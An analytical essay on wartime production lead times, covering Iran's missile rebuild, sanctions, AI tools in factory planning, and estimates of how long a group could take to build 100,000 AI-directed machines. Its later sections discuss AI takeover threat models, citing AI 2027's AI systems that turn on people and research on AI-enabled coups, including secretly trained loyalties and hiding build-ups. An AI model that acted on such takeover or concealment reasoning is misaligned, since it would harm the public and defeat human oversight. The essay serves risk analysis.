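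Much of this may be assembly rather than full production. Before the war, Iran had stored finished warheads, airframes and guidance systems underground, and the officials in the Journal's report said it was mainly using that stock. *Iran races to rebuild missile arsenal* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) cites a November finding by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, that final assembly had largely survived but output of raw materials, engine parts and warheads was still low.

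How long Iran can keep building 50 missiles a month depends on how many parts it has stored. The US official thought it had enough for at least a couple of hundred missiles, or about four months of production. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, thought it could have enough for hundreds or possibly thousands. Parts for 2,000 missiles would last more than three years. Building 50 a month is therefore good evidence that Iran can restart assembly within months, but weak evidence that it has rebuilt the industry that makes the parts.

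Reports also conflict on how much rebuilding has begun. In October, War on the Rocks reported little evidence of repairs at the old production sites, perhaps because Iran expects more strikes there. The Journal reported satellite images of rebuilding that worried Israeli officials. Both could be true if Iran is moving production instead of repairing the old sites. Vilches Arguello reports new tunnelling at three major military sites. Damage to chemical plants, the loss of mixers and an American blockade of Iranian ports make full production harder to restore than it was after June 2025.

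The stock figures for 2026 are also uncertain. Iran has fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles since February, according to Bloomberg, and subtracting those from 2,500 leaves only 300, not 1,700. Both stock figures probably cover only missiles that can reach Israel, while many of those fired were shorter-range types aimed at Gulf states. The Soufan Center (2026) also thinks American and Israeli intelligence probably underestimated the stock before the war. Lamson calls public estimates "all over the map", according to Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly*.

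Drone production should recover faster. Kasapoğlu expects this in *Between Attrition and Adaptation* because the industry is modular and dispersed, and Nadimi also thinks Iran could rebuild important parts of it relatively quickly. Al-Ahed News reported that a US official told CNN in May that Iran might need until November to fully restore its drone attack capability. Lamson estimated that Iran still had thousands of Shahed-type drones in May. That figure isn't a measure of production, because some of the drones were left from before the war and Russia had reportedly sent complete drones.

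### Whether sanctions failed

Sanctions did not stop Iran from building one of the largest missile arsenals in the Middle East and enough drones to supply Russia as well. The United States began sanctioning suppliers in the 1980s, and the UN restricted missile supplies to Iran from December 2006. Iran continued to receive shipments of propellant ingredients after the UN reimposed its sanctions in September 2025.

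The other reading is that sanctions slowed the build-up and limited its quality. Iran took about ten years to go from the first Shahab-3 test to 100 missiles, and in 2009 it had fewer than 50 launchers for them. China reportedly agreed in 1993 to sell Iran its M-11 missile but apparently never delivered it, so Iran could not simply buy a better design. In April 2024 Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched, although strong air defences explain much of that.

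Sanctions can't explain all of the delay. The UN restrictions began 22 years after the first Scuds arrived, when Iran already had its own missile production lines. After 1988 Iran was also not fighting a major war, so it had less reason to spend heavily on mass production. The sanctions were probably most effective where Iran needed a specific machine or part with few suppliers, such as a planetary mixer. They were less effective at restricting chemicals and ordinary electronics, which many firms sell.

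Russia's experience with the Shahed suggests that money and demand mattered at least as much. Russia was also under heavy sanctions, but it could build 2,700 of its version a month less than three years after the leaked estimate of 500 airframes a year in Iran. It had a larger economy than Iran, an urgent war and easy access to Chinese parts. Iran probably could have built drones much faster in the 2010s if it had been willing and able to pay for them, although broader economic sanctions presumably left it with less money.

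## Whether AI design and planning tools can shorten lead times

Russia saved years of development by licensing the Shahed from Iran. AI tools might save a manufacturer some of that time without a foreign partner, because much of the work before production is drawings, calculations and plans. Faster software does much less to shorten the rest of the work, which is cutting metal, putting up buildings, testing weapons and getting approvals.

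### Information work and physical work

A conversion's lead time has seven main parts, and most of them mix the two kinds of work.

| Step | Information work | Physical or legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, computer models, choice of parts | Building and trying prototypes |
| Drawings and process planning | Drawings, order of operations, machine programs | Trial runs on real machines |
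| Tooling | Designing dies and fixtures | Making, fitting and correcting them |
| Plant | Layout and simulation | Permits, construction, power supply, delivery of machines |
| Supplier qualification | Finding firms and comparing quotes | Sample parts, inspections, formal approval |
| Testing | Planning tests and analysing results | Flying, firing and certifying the weapon |
| Hiring | Finding candidates, writing training material | Background checks, moving staff, practice on the job |

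Drawings and process planning are the closest to pure information work. AI could probably have done much of Ford's redrawing of the B-24 much faster. Tooling is mostly physical work, because after an engineer designs a die, a toolmaker still has to make and correct it.

### A bound on the saving

If software makes a share f of the critical path s times faster, then

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

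Speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a factory conversion takes 24 months, and software makes a quarter of the critical path ten times faster. Those six months shrink to 0.6, but the other 18 don't change, so the conversion takes 18.6 months. Even if the software did its part instantly, the conversion would take 18 months.

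Halving the lead time requires f = 0.5 / (1 − 1/s), where f is the share of the lead time that software can speed up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. With a tenfold speed-up, f would have to be about 56 per cent, or 13.3 of the 24 months. With a twofold speed-up, software would have to speed up every step on the path. If f is below 50 per cent, no speed-up is enough.

The 1951 timetable for a jet fighter gives a rough idea of f for a completely new weapon. Work on the first experimental aircraft began around month 16 of 48. If everything before that was information work that AI could do ten times faster, the 48 months would fall to about 34. This estimate is likely to be too optimistic, because about half of those 16 months went on contracting, not engineering. A company converting its plant to make a finished design has less design work to speed up.

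The formula also assumes that the same chain of steps still determines the total lead time after one step is shortened. If the drawings are ready six months early but the machine tools still arrive on the original date, the plant may not start any sooner.

But software can also reduce physical work indirectly. Engineers who find a fault in a simulation may not have to remake a die, and a design that doesn't use a scarce part avoids the wait for it. Late information can also leave a factory idle, as it did at Humber. So the share f can be larger than the share of time people spend at desks.

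### What the tools have saved so far

Most of the published savings are for single tasks, and most of the figures come from companies that sell or use the software. The table draws on Modern Machine Shop's *Automating Part Programming Cuts the Time to Engaging Work*, *SemaPLC* (2026), a BMW Group press release, the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) and ManufacturingTomorrow's *New AI solution launched to accelerate the CNC machining estimating process* (2024).

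| Task | Before | With software | Whose figure | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining program for one part | 4 to 8 hours | about 40 minutes | Vendor (CloudNC) | Labour |
| Controller software for an automated line | about one person-month | 45% less on average | The tool's developers | Development time, probably mostly labour |
| Checking that a new car fits through the line | almost four weeks | three days | BMW | Calendar time for this step |
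| Submarine schedule planning | 160 hours | under 10 minutes | US Navy | Labour |
| Material reviews at a naval shipyard | weeks | under an hour | US Navy | Apparently calendar time for this step |
| Preparing quotes for machined parts | not given | about 70% less | A customer, in the vendor's publicity | Probably labour |

None of these sources reports that a plant opened earlier or that a customer received a weapon sooner.

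CloudNC's tool, CAM Assist, generates the paths that a computer-controlled machine follows to cut a part. Its chief executive says it gets most supported parts about 80 per cent of the way to a finished program, but some complex ones no more than 30 per cent. A Florida machine shop told Modern Machine Shop that the tool cut programming time for each variant of one part from 45–60 minutes to 5–10 minutes. The company counts more than 1,000 shops as users (Scott, 2025, *CAM Assist now used by over 1,000 machine shops globally*), so the tool probably saves labour.

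Whether faster programming also saves calendar time depends on what else the plant is waiting for. Suppose a weapon has 1,000 machined parts, each part's program takes six hours to write, and the plant has ten programmers (the numbers are invented). Writing all the programs takes nearly four months. At 42 minutes a program, it takes less than two weeks. But if the plant has to wait a year for its machine tools, the programmers can finish during the wait with either method, so the faster one doesn't bring production forward.

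Once production starts, faster cutting matters more than faster programming. Siemens says its software reduced machining time by 20 per cent at one aerospace supplier. A machine that spent all its time machining could then make up to 25 per cent more parts.

Research on fully automatic machining plans is further from factory use. *CNCGEN* (2026) used about 50,000 synthetic machining sequences to train and check its system, then tested it on 800 real ones. It scored the results by comparing the shape of a simulated part with the intended shape on a grid of 4 mm cells, which is far too coarse to show whether an engine part would meet its tolerances.

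The 45 per cent time saving on controller software comes from internal project reports, with no sign of a comparison group. If the figure is right, one engineer saves about two weeks, less than 2 per cent of a 24-month lead time even if all of that work is on the critical path.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports much worse results from a small controlled trial. Four experienced engineers at an automation firm programmed industrial robots with and without an AI agent, on two days eight weeks apart. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On the second, they finished 1 of 9 with it and 5 of 9 without it. The agent matched or beat manual programming on only one kind of task, writing many nearly identical movements between given positions.

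The engineers asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma. It then regenerated large parts of the program and often lost work that had been correct. It also couldn't see the simulated robot. Because its customers' data were confidential, the firm used its own server to run an open-weight model that was weaker than the best available in 2026. The engineers would probably have done better with a better model and more practice. But many arms manufacturers also have to protect their designs, so they may face similar restrictions.

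BMW's collision check is better evidence of a saving in calendar time. Staff used to guide a real car body through the production lines, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty the dip tanks in the paint shop. BMW now simulates the check using 3D scans of the plant. This saves about three and a half weeks, or 3 per cent of a 24-month lead time, if nothing else delays the launch.

The Navy's scheduling figure for Ship OS, software from the data company Palantir, implies a speed-up of almost a thousandfold, but scheduling is a tiny part of building a submarine. Breaking Defense (2025) describes a two-year programme whose value is still unproven. Ground News' *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* reports that Palantir's pay depends on meeting targets such as cutting the delivery time for valves from 12 months to 10, a reduction of only a sixth.

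Better schedules may help shipyards find bottlenecks, but they can't supply missing workers or parts. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that a group of 13 new destroyers was 55 months late, up from 41 a year before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed hiring difficulties, the supply chain and frequent design changes.

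No comparable public measurements seem to exist for designing tooling or finding suppliers. Faster quotes make it easier to approach more firms, but the formal approval that follows can take years, as it does for Patriot parts.

### Testing the T-7A

Boeing's T-7A, a jet trainer for the US Air Force, shows how much time testing can take even when engineers have good digital models. Boeing made thousands of changes to the digital design, which promoters had presented as revolutionary, within five years of winning the contract in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Boeing Unlikely to Meet Revised T-7 Schedule*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said digital methods were efficient but did not show how an unfamiliar design would work. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he told reporters, according to Defense One (2023).

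The ejection seat caused much of the trouble. Two of its tests were 15 months apart, partly because Boeing paused to change the design after earlier results. In 2023 GAO expected the remaining tests to take about two years, according to Breaking Defense's *Boeing backs T-7 amid stinging GAO report* (2023). The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports that development testing of the aircraft should now finish in late 2027. The Air Force approved the first production aircraft in April 2026, but according to MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029*, full-rate production has slipped to 2029, which would be 11 years after the contract.

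An uncrewed weapon has no pilot to eject, so it needs less testing than the T-7A, especially in wartime. American weapon programmes may also be able to save some time, because GAO finds that most still do not fully use its recommended development practices, which include digital engineering.

### General Motors at Saginaw

Companies have tried before to speed up manufacturing with computers. General Motors began a large automation campaign in 1982 and announced its "Factory of the Future" project in 1984, according to Assembly Magazine. It spent $52 million on a demonstration plant in Saginaw, Michigan, to make axles for front-wheel-drive cars. The plant had only 42 workers over two shifts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*.

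The plant was slow to start. In 1988, four years after the announcement, the machining area was working, but assembly had barely reached commissioning. GM had not yet built the automated system that would gather parts for assembly (Kochan, 1988, *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts*). GM eventually closed the plant, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, which blames robots that could not fit bumpers or paint properly. Those faults match GM's car plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, better than a plant that made axles.

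The Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with 260 robots and was still running at half capacity a year later, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*. Technicians sometimes stopped the line for hours to fix software. Production improved after managers removed unproven equipment, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005). In 1986 GM also dropped a plan to move its next family cars between workstations on automated carriers, because the system's faults would have made the cars late. GM's best US plant for productivity and quality was a much simpler one it ran with Toyota in California, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*.

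Today's robots have better vision and are easier to reprogram, so GM's failure doesn't show that AI would fail at the same jobs. But it suggests that a manufacturer in a hurry takes a risk by combining a new product with a new production method. General Dynamics had a similar problem at Mesquite when it tried to save time with an unproven process for making shells.

### DARPA's attempt to go five times faster

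In 2010 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Adaptive Vehicle Make, a programme that aimed to develop complex military vehicles at least five times faster. By the formula above, this would require speeding up at least 80 per cent of the critical path, so better design software alone was unlikely to be enough. DARPA therefore also included manufacturing and much of the testing.

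DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview* describes how engineers built a library of more than 1,000 components, such as engines and transmissions, with models of each one's shape and behavior. A designer set the requirements, and the software tried combinations of components, rejected those that broke the rules and simulated the rest on land and in water. Another set of tools checked whether a network of factories could make the design, estimated the cost and schedule, and wrote instructions for machines and workers.

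DARPA chose an amphibious infantry vehicle as the test case and held a public contest to design its drivetrain. It announced the winners in April 2013 and began building and testing the design. According to DARPA (2014), early results showed that the tools could produce workable designs and that the manufacturing side could build them "correctly and rapidly".

In February 2014 the agency decided to hand the programme to a new manufacturing institute years ahead of plan, and cancelled the two remaining contests. It presented this as a success but admitted that the software was less mature than a commercial product. It apparently never tested the fivefold goal on a complete vehicle.

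DARPA had not finished testing the manufacturing tool that planned molten-metal channels for castings, and the tool that wrote machine programs handled only simple shapes. Iowa State University's *Iowa State chosen as partner in $48 million DARPA project* describes another process that could start milling a part within minutes of receiving a 3D model, with no human input. Automated machine programming is more than a decade old and has not made new weapons quick to produce.

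### AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar are much more optimistic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They argue that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise each of them and coordinate the whole factory.

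The estimate multiplies three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better planning might triple output. If AI takes over office work, many office workers could move to manual jobs, perhaps doubling the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

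Wartime production gives some support to the idea that AI design and planning tools can shorten lead times. Boeing cut the labour needed to build a B-17 by a factor of nine, mostly through better organisation and tools. According to The Economist, a Siemens factory at Amberg in Germany makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. But its output doubled only about every eight years, and the plant gained many new machines over the period.

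Multiplying the three factors probably overstates the gain. The best firms may have better machines as well as better managers, and AI advice can't supply machines. They may also employ the best workers, in which case the estimate counts part of that advantage twice. Extra workers can run night shifts on existing equipment, but beyond that they need more tools and materials, and the slowest input still limits output.

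AI could raise a plant's output without shortening its lead time, because a plant can't make anything until it has its tooling, however well AI directs its staff. Forethought itself says a new factory takes one to two years. AI could help more after production starts, if it could supply in advance what a plant normally learns by making hundreds of units. In Johnstone's learning-curve example, a plant takes about 16 months to build its first thousand units. If the first unit took only as much labour as the thousandth, the plant would need about 11 months, but the wait before production starts would be just as long.

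People also need time to trust new methods and parts. The Florida machine shop using CAM Assist said its biggest hurdle was getting shop-floor workers to trust the software. A buyer of missile motors has more at stake and will usually want to test samples from a new supplier. Buyers of cheap drones can be less strict because they expect to lose many to jamming.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is at least as optimistic about the long run, when robots do all the physical work. But even assuming AI that can do any cognitive job a person can, he expects total economic output to take several years to double at first, partly because the machine tools needed to build more robots are scarce. In the meantime, he expects higher prices to bring idle and underused factories back into production.

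## How long building an AI-directed force would take

Several forecasters have used wartime production to estimate how quickly advanced AI could acquire robots. Most wanted to know when robots could replace human workers, so they asked how long it would take to make millions or billions. An armed force could need far fewer, which changes the answer considerably.

### Forecasts based on the Second World War

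Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated in January 2025 that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes the factories could produce half that weight in robots, which gives about 840 million a year, and he rounds this up to a billion. He expects growth to take much longer without the car factories, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles every year.

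The wartime record is less encouraging than this suggests, because converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took as long as building a new one. Switching a car factory to robots may be easier, because robots use many of the same kinds of parts as electric cars. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, but that plant was only changing from one kind of vehicle to another, so a switch to robots could take longer.

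A comparison by weight also leaves out parts that car factories don't make. Each large joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, count six planetary reducers in a fairly simple humanoid. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times that supply, but they think reducer output could rise only 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped. A reader who commented on Todd's article similarly argued that factories usually run short of parts or materials before they run short of floor space. The reader expected robots to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

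Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Todd with a higher estimate of how fast wartime production grew. He guessed that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. From this, he suggested that robot production might go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years, even without superintelligent AI.

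The United States accepted 7.9 times as many military aircraft in 1942 as in 1940, and their total airframe weight was about 13 times as great. The record therefore supports tenfold growth in two years, but not in one. Kokotajlo's forecast requires tenfold growth every year for five years, which means doubling every 3.6 months. If robot output instead rose tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled annually, as he thought aircraft output had, it would reach eight million a year after five years, less than 1 per cent of the billion that five years of tenfold growth would produce.

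Denain and Rivière collected growth rates from several sudden jumps in demand. The last column of the table converts their figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
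| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

None of these cases grew close to tenfold a year, and the fastest, synthetic rubber, started from almost nothing. Ukraine's own drone output doubled about every ten months, so the slow figure for drones probably reflects a large base of civilian production. The figure for shells is faster than the rate for American production alone, which doubled every three years.

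AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, bases its industrial buildup on wartime conversion but assumes that superintelligent AI manages the whole process. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in mid-2028. They waive regulations there, and AI acts as central planner, directing human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

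Denain and Rivière project that the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Reaching a million a month within a year of that would require a 60-fold rise, or a doubling every two months, which is five times as fast as American aircraft production grew. In his reply to Todd, Kokotajlo cited SpaceX, which seemed to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, as evidence that better management can overcome bottlenecks. But that example compares only two companies, and neither was trying to multiply its output 60-fold in a year. However, the robots in AI 2027 are of many types, and the world already makes about 2.75 million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. Making a million robots a month is a much weaker claim if they are simple machines rather than humanoids.

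Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers are in charge and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They also think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable, because Ukraine has shown that drone output can grow before anyone builds large factories. Their forecast fits the record better than the others, partly because it allows most of 2028 for building plants before humanoid output rises much.

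### Reasons to expect slower growth

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. After someone builds a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones into use.

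Much of Lee's case is about repair. He argues that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however many a plant can make. His example is Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't, although the company has grown. He also thinks particular workers hold much of the knowledge in industries such as chipmaking, so an AI with all the textbooks might need decades to restart the plants without those workers.

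Cotra replies that companies are already making thousands of humanoid robots, and that these are not very useful yet mainly because their control software is poor. If the software improved, AI could use those robots immediately. She also expects AI systems to learn unfamiliar physical tasks by trial and error. Both may be right, but about different machines. A walking robot with good hands has many parts that can wear out, whereas a one-way attack drone only has to work once.

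Lee's range is fairly consistent with wartime growth rates. If humanoid output started at 16,000 a year, the estimate for 2025, and doubled every ten months, it would reach 100 million a year after about ten and a half years and a billion a year after about 13. To reach those levels much sooner, robot makers would have to grow faster than American aircraft makers did in wartime, and keep that up for a decade rather than four years.

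According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics often argue both that a shortage of computing power will slow the improvement of AI and that factory construction and regulation will slow its effect on the economy. They expect each delay to prolong the other, so that the whole change takes decades.

Even the optimists estimate that a robot economy would take longer to double than the ten months American aircraft output took in wartime. Binder used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years even with construction delays. Forethought also estimates about a year for the first doubling of self-reproducing robots, although its appendix ends with "a few years". A wartime industry can grow faster than the economy around it by taking workers and metal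 from everything else, but not indefinitely. Automating the economy would do more to extend growth than to speed up the arrival of the first machines.

Most of this argument is about numbers of robots that an armed force might never need. A force of 100,000 would be a thousandth of Lee's lower figure, so someone could share all his doubts about replacing human workers and still expect a group to be able to build that many within a few years.

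### The time to build 100,000 machines

Suppose a group's plants make r machines a month at the start and output doubles every d months. After t months they have made

total = r × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

The part in the last bracket grows as the monthly rate multiplies, and d / ln 2 converts growth in the rate into a sum over the whole period. Solving for the time gives

t = d × log₂(1 + total × ln 2 / (r × d))

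An example target is 100,000 machines, which is also the number of men in the German army when Hitler took office. If plants start at 1,000 machines a month and output doubles every 14 months, reaching the target takes 14 × log₂(1 + 100,000 × 0.693 / (1,000 × 14)), or about 36 months. If output doubles every eight months instead, it takes about 26 months. If the plants start at 10,000 a month and output doubles every 14 months, it takes only about eight months.

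Starting capacity matters more than growth rate here only because it varies much more. Proportional changes in the two have about the same effect: doubling the starting rate from 1,000 to 2,000 a month cuts the 36 months to 25, and halving the doubling time cuts it to 24. But most of the wartime ramps doubled in 6 to 18 months once production was under way, while starting rates differ by a factor of hundreds. For example, suppliers to the American Drone Dominance programme had shipped about 3,000 drones by June 2026, a number Ukraine's manufacturers make in three or four hours.

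The formula covers only the time after production starts, so the lead time has to be added. It also counts every machine as usable. If a fifth of output goes to spare parts, as it did in the American Air Corps in 1941, the plants have to make the equivalent of 125,000 machines to supply 100,000, and production takes about 40 months instead of 36.

Losses can matter much more. If machines last L months on average before they crash, wear out or hit a target, the number in service after t months is

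force = r × (2^(t/d) − e^(−t/L)) / (ln 2 / d + 1/L)

With a starting rate of 10,000 a month, a doubling time of 14 months and an average machine life of a year, building a force of 100,000 working machines takes 11 months, compared with eight if none were lost. If the machines last only three months, it takes about 27 months, and by then the plants have built roughly 570,000. For an armed force, Lee's worry about repair matters most because of its effect on how long machines last. A group that stores its machines until it needs them avoids most of these losses but learns less about whether they work.

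### Four starting points

The table applies the first formula to different builders. The times are rough estimates that exclude losses and any delays from shortages of money, parts or explosives.

| Builder | Starting rate a month | Doubling time | Lead time | Time to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a drone industry, small drones (Ukraine) | about 600,000 | – | none | under a week |
| State with a drone industry, long-range attack drones (Russia) | 6,000 | 11 months | none | 11 months |
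| State starting from civilian plants | 1,000 | 8 to 14 months | 8 to 24 months | 3 to 5 years |
| New company or faction | 200 | 10 months | 6 to 24 months | 5 to 6 years |
| Group that takes the state first | The state's | The state's | The state's | As for the state, from when it gains control of industry |

A government that already makes drones in large numbers would hardly have to wait for them. Ukraine's manufacturers make seven to nine million a year, or 100,000 every four or five days. Russia could stockpile 100,000 of its much larger Gerans in 11 months if its army used none in the meantime. The wait would mostly be for reliable software, and for the better cameras and onboard computers that each drone might need to run it.

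The eight-month lead time for a government starting from civilian plants is the time Chrysler took to go from contract to first tank. Tesla took about as long to go from groundbreaking to trial cars in Shanghai, but Denain and Rivière estimate that an equivalent project outside China would take two years or more. The starting rate of 1,000 a month is an assumption, close to Russia's average for Shahed-type drones in 2024. AI tools might shorten the lead time by some months but would not remove the wait for machinery.

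Small drones could be much quicker to build. Ukraine passed 100,000 within two years of the invasion, though it relied on Chinese parts. A government that China refused to supply would probably take longer.

A company would have more trouble securing supplies and staying unnoticed than paying for the force. At the American programme's early target price of $5,000 each, 100,000 small drones would cost $500 million. The same number of small humanoids would cost about $1.35 billion at the $13,500 that Binder gives for Unitree's G1. The largest AI companies could pay either amount, but they cannot make suppliers serve them first, and a private buyer of 100,000 warheads would attract attention immediately.

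An established robot maker would need less time than a newcomer. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots, according to Denain and Rivière, which would be about 2,700 robots a month in 2025. If it kept every robot it made and its output doubled every ten months, it would have 100,000 unarmed robots in a year and a half, but no income from sales in that time.

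Denain and Rivière's estimate of output per square foot implies that a plant making 100,000 humanoids a year would need only about 1.1 million square feet, roughly the size of the Castle Bromwich factory. But it would use a fifth of the world's current supply of planetary reducers, so other robot makers would notice. They might not suspect anything, because a company that sells warehouse robots has an ordinary reason to make a lot of them.

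A faction that takes the state before building its force starts with the state's production rate and command powers. The Nazi leadership secured control at home in about 18 months with hardly any new weapons, but it began ordering aircraft in its first year, so taking control and rearming overlapped. AI 2027 follows the same order. Its AI systems become trusted advisers to most senior officials around the end of 2027, before they have any robot factories, and don't turn on people until 2030.

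This order is probably the most dangerous of the four in a country with a large drone industry. The group would not have to hide its production, and could have large numbers of machines within weeks of gaining control. In a country without such an industry, the group would depend for years on soldiers and police who could still change their minds.

### Whether a takeover needs new factories

The most detailed study of this subject is probably *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers several routes to power, only one of which is building new weapons. In others, a head of state uses military AI systems that obey him personally, or insiders at an AI company secretly train the systems to obey them. Those routes start with machines that the armed forces have already bought, so the time to take control depends on software and access. The paper also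 points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

This is a serious problem for any estimate based on production. If a state already has 100,000 machines that AI can direct, whoever gains control of them doesn't need to produce any. The estimates in the table then apply to the state's original purchase, which may have been legal and unrelated to a coup.

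However, existing arsenals are harder to use without people than they seem. Most drones in service in 2026 need a pilot, so a group that wanted to operate without pilots would have to fit new hardware or wait for the next generation of drones. Warheads are usually stored separately, under human guard. The danger therefore depends on how much of an arsenal AI can already operate without people at any step, and that share was probably small in 2026, even in Ukraine.

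A group may also need far fewer than 100,000 machines. Plants that start at 1,000 a month and double their monthly output every 14 months would make 10,000 in about eight months and 100,000 in about 36. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Göring's 50,000 auxiliary police worked alongside the regular police, and the army chose not to intervene. A robot force that had to act against the police and army would need to be much larger or better armed.

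The type of machine matters at least as much. A small attack drone can kill or threaten people, which may be enough to seize a parliament or frighten a general, but it can't search a house, guard a prisoner or keep a power station running. A group that wants to govern afterwards would need machines that can do these jobs, unless enough people keep working for it. Such machines are closer to the robots that Lee thinks are decades away from mass use.

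New production may therefore matter more for keeping power than for taking it. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them, and that full automation would end that need. A ruler could take power with existing forces and then spend the three to five years in the table replacing the people he depends on. During that time, those people could still remove him.

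### Workers, pilots and rivals

Ukraine's drones still need people to assemble, transport, arm and fly them. If a shortage of pilots limits Ukraine's strikes, AI direction could remove that limit and make each month's drone output more useful, but people would still have to transport and arm the drones.

Cotra suggests that AI could direct a small number of unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, relying on them for manual work but not for knowledge. Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, but thinks that running a whole society this way would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would not put up with it. An armed force needs far fewer people, but even a few thousand armourers and mechanics could refuse to work or warn someone.

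To do loading and repair without people, a group would need general-purpose robots, and most humanoids sold so far can't do much useful work. The obstacle is their limited ability, not world output. If output keeps doubling every six months from the 2025 rate of 16,000 a year, manufacturers will make a total of 100,000 humanoids in about 20 months. Denain and Rivière call that growth rate anomalous because many buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

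Rivals will also be building. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This holds only if both sides start from the same level and grow at the same rate. A rival that starts two years late, but with four times the capacity the leader started with, catches up immediately. In AI 2027, the United States and China arm at the same time and neither gets far enough ahead to win, so they agree to stop.

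Foreign rivals would probably notice a large build-up. Analysts have followed the growth of Russia's plant at Alabuga and counted Iran's casting pits from satellite photographs. A government could still try to hide its build-up, as Germany did until 1935, and small drone workshops would be easier to hide than a bomber plant.

Rivals at home matter more if the purpose is to take over a country. An 11-month build-up could be complete before a court or legislature finished investigating it. A four-year build-up would last as long as an American presidential term and need new money from Congress several times.
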